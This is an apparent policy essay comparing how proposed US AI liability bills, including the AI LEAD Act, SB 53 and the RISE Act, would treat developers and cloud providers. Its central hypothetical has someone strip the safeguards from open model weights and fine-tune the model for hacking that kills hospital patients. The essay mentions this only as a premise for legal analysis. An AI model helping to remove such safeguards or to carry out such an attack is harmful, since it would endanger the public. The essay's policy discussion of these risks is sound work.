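In March 2026 Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, proposed a draft bill, the Trump America AI Act, that would impose a federal duty of care on AI developers and deployers. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) explains that the bill would override some state AI rules but let states enact stronger protections. The law firm doubts that this would produce the single federal rulebook the draft is meant to create.

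### A cyberattack with a fine-tuned open model

Suppose a large American developer publishes the weights of a capable model under a license that permits modification. Someone using a false name removes the safeguards, trains the model further on hacking, and uploads the result. A foreign gang runs it on machines rented from an American cloud company and disables several hospitals. One hundred patients die, a loss of $1 billion at $10 million a life. The police find neither the gang nor the person who modified the model.

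| Text | Who might pay | What someone would have to prove |
|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | The developer, up to $1 billion | The families: a defect or carelessness, and that it caused the deaths |
| Future of Life Institute's strict liability bill | The developer, up to $1 billion | The families: that a model the bill covers caused the catastrophe |
| SB 53 | The developer, up to $1 million per violation, to the state | The attorney general: that the developer broke its plan or another duty |
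| RISE Act | Whoever is liable under existing law | The families: whatever existing law requires |

The RISE Act does not apply here because the gang members are not licensed professionals serving clients. Under SB 53, a developer that had followed its plan and reported what it knew would owe no penalty.

The outcome under the AI LEAD Act is harder to predict. A developer is not strictly liable for harm caused solely by a substantial modification, but a modification does not count as substantial if the developer authorized it or should reasonably have anticipated it. This developer's license allowed people to change the model, and anyone who publishes weights should expect some users to remove the safeguards. The developer would also have to argue that the changes were the only cause of the harm, which is difficult if the original model was already good at hacking.

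The families would still have to identify a defect. To claim careless design, they would normally have to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger. That alternative might be removing some hacking skills before publishing the model, or offering the model only through the developer's own servers. If courts accepted the second option, developers could be found careless merely for publishing a model that others could misuse. The families would also have to overcome the argument that the gang's crime broke the chain of causation, or that the crime would have succeeded with another model.

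Several of the proposed duties would be useless once the weights were public. Under Anthropic's draft, a judge could order the developer to suspend the model, and under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Department of Homeland Security could order the developer to shut it down, but neither order would affect the gang's copy. A power to block release would work better if the government recognized the danger in time.

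### Whether any proposal reaches the compute provider

None of these texts expressly makes compute providers liable for such an attack. The AI LEAD Act defines a deployer as anyone who "uses or operates" an AI system for a third party. A company that only rents out machines operates the machines, not the AI system, so it would probably fall outside that definition. A cloud company that runs a model for customers as a ready-made service is more likely to be a deployer.

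That distinction could be expensive for a cloud company. Suppose an American cloud company offered, as a service, an original model from a Chinese developer that an American court could not reach. If the company counted as a deployer, the bill could make it liable for everything the developer would have owed. The bill would require foreign developers to appoint an agent in the United States to receive legal papers, but a developer might still have no money there. The cloud company might demand insurance from the developer or stop offering the model.

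SB 1047, which the California legislature passed and Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required companies that rent out large computing clusters to identify customers who used enough computing power to train a very large model, and to be able to shut down those customers' work. SB 53 dropped these duties, which would have helped investigators identify who trained the original model in the example, but probably not who fine-tuned it, because fine-tuning needs far less computing power.

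### Innovation, open models and vague standards

The sponsors of the AI LEAD Act expect liability to stop companies from rushing unsafe products to market. In *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims Against AI*, published by Senator Josh Hawley's office, they say companies could still develop useful systems. The Senate Judiciary Committee adds that the bill does not prescribe particular safety steps. This is an advantage over detailed regulation, because a developer usually knows more than a legislator about how to make its own model safer.

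Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI With New Legal and Regulatory* (2025) argues that the AI LEAD Act and another Hawley bill would set back American AI and the economy. The threat of liability can help keep companies out of a market, as it did with nuclear suppliers in India. But a modest increase in liability is unlikely to drive away the largest AI companies, which already sell their products despite the risk of negligence suits. Small developers are in more danger because the AI LEAD Act covers reputational injury and some emotional distress as well as deaths, and a start-up could go bankrupt defending many small claims it would eventually win. A law limited to catastrophes would avoid most of those legal costs.

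Vague standards make this worse. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* points out that the AI LEAD Act excuses victims from proving an alternative design if the actual design was "manifestly unreasonable," but does not define the phrase. The Hawley-Murphy bill's reference to reasonable limits on hacking skills is similarly vague. Courts have clarified equally vague standards for cars and medicines over decades of cases. AI developers would have to make expensive decisions before courts clarified these standards, and some would be too cautious while others would gamble that courts would be lenient.

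According to the Senate Judiciary Committee, the AI LEAD Act would apply retroactively, covering any suit filed after it became law, whenever the harm had occurred. Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) raises concerns about fairness. As with Superfund, retroactive liability could pay for past harm but not prevent it. Bexis (2025), writing on a product liability law blog, also objects that the bill's findings blame chatbots for teenagers' deaths although no court had decided that question.

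The choice is hardest for open models. Making a developer pay for foreseeable misuse would give it a reason to test a model thoroughly before publishing it, and would provide money for victims who could never find the attacker. But it could also lead the developer not to publish at all, which would hurt legitimate users, such as Hugging Face when it investigated the July break-in.

A legislature could reduce that loss by applying strict liability only to open models that exceed a specified threshold of dangerous ability in tests before release. Developers of weaker models could then publish them without insuring against every possible crime. The rule would depend on good tests, and someone might later train a dangerous skill into a model that had tested below the threshold. Victims would then need a public fund or some other source of compensation, since neither the careful developer nor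 an attacker who could not be found would pay.
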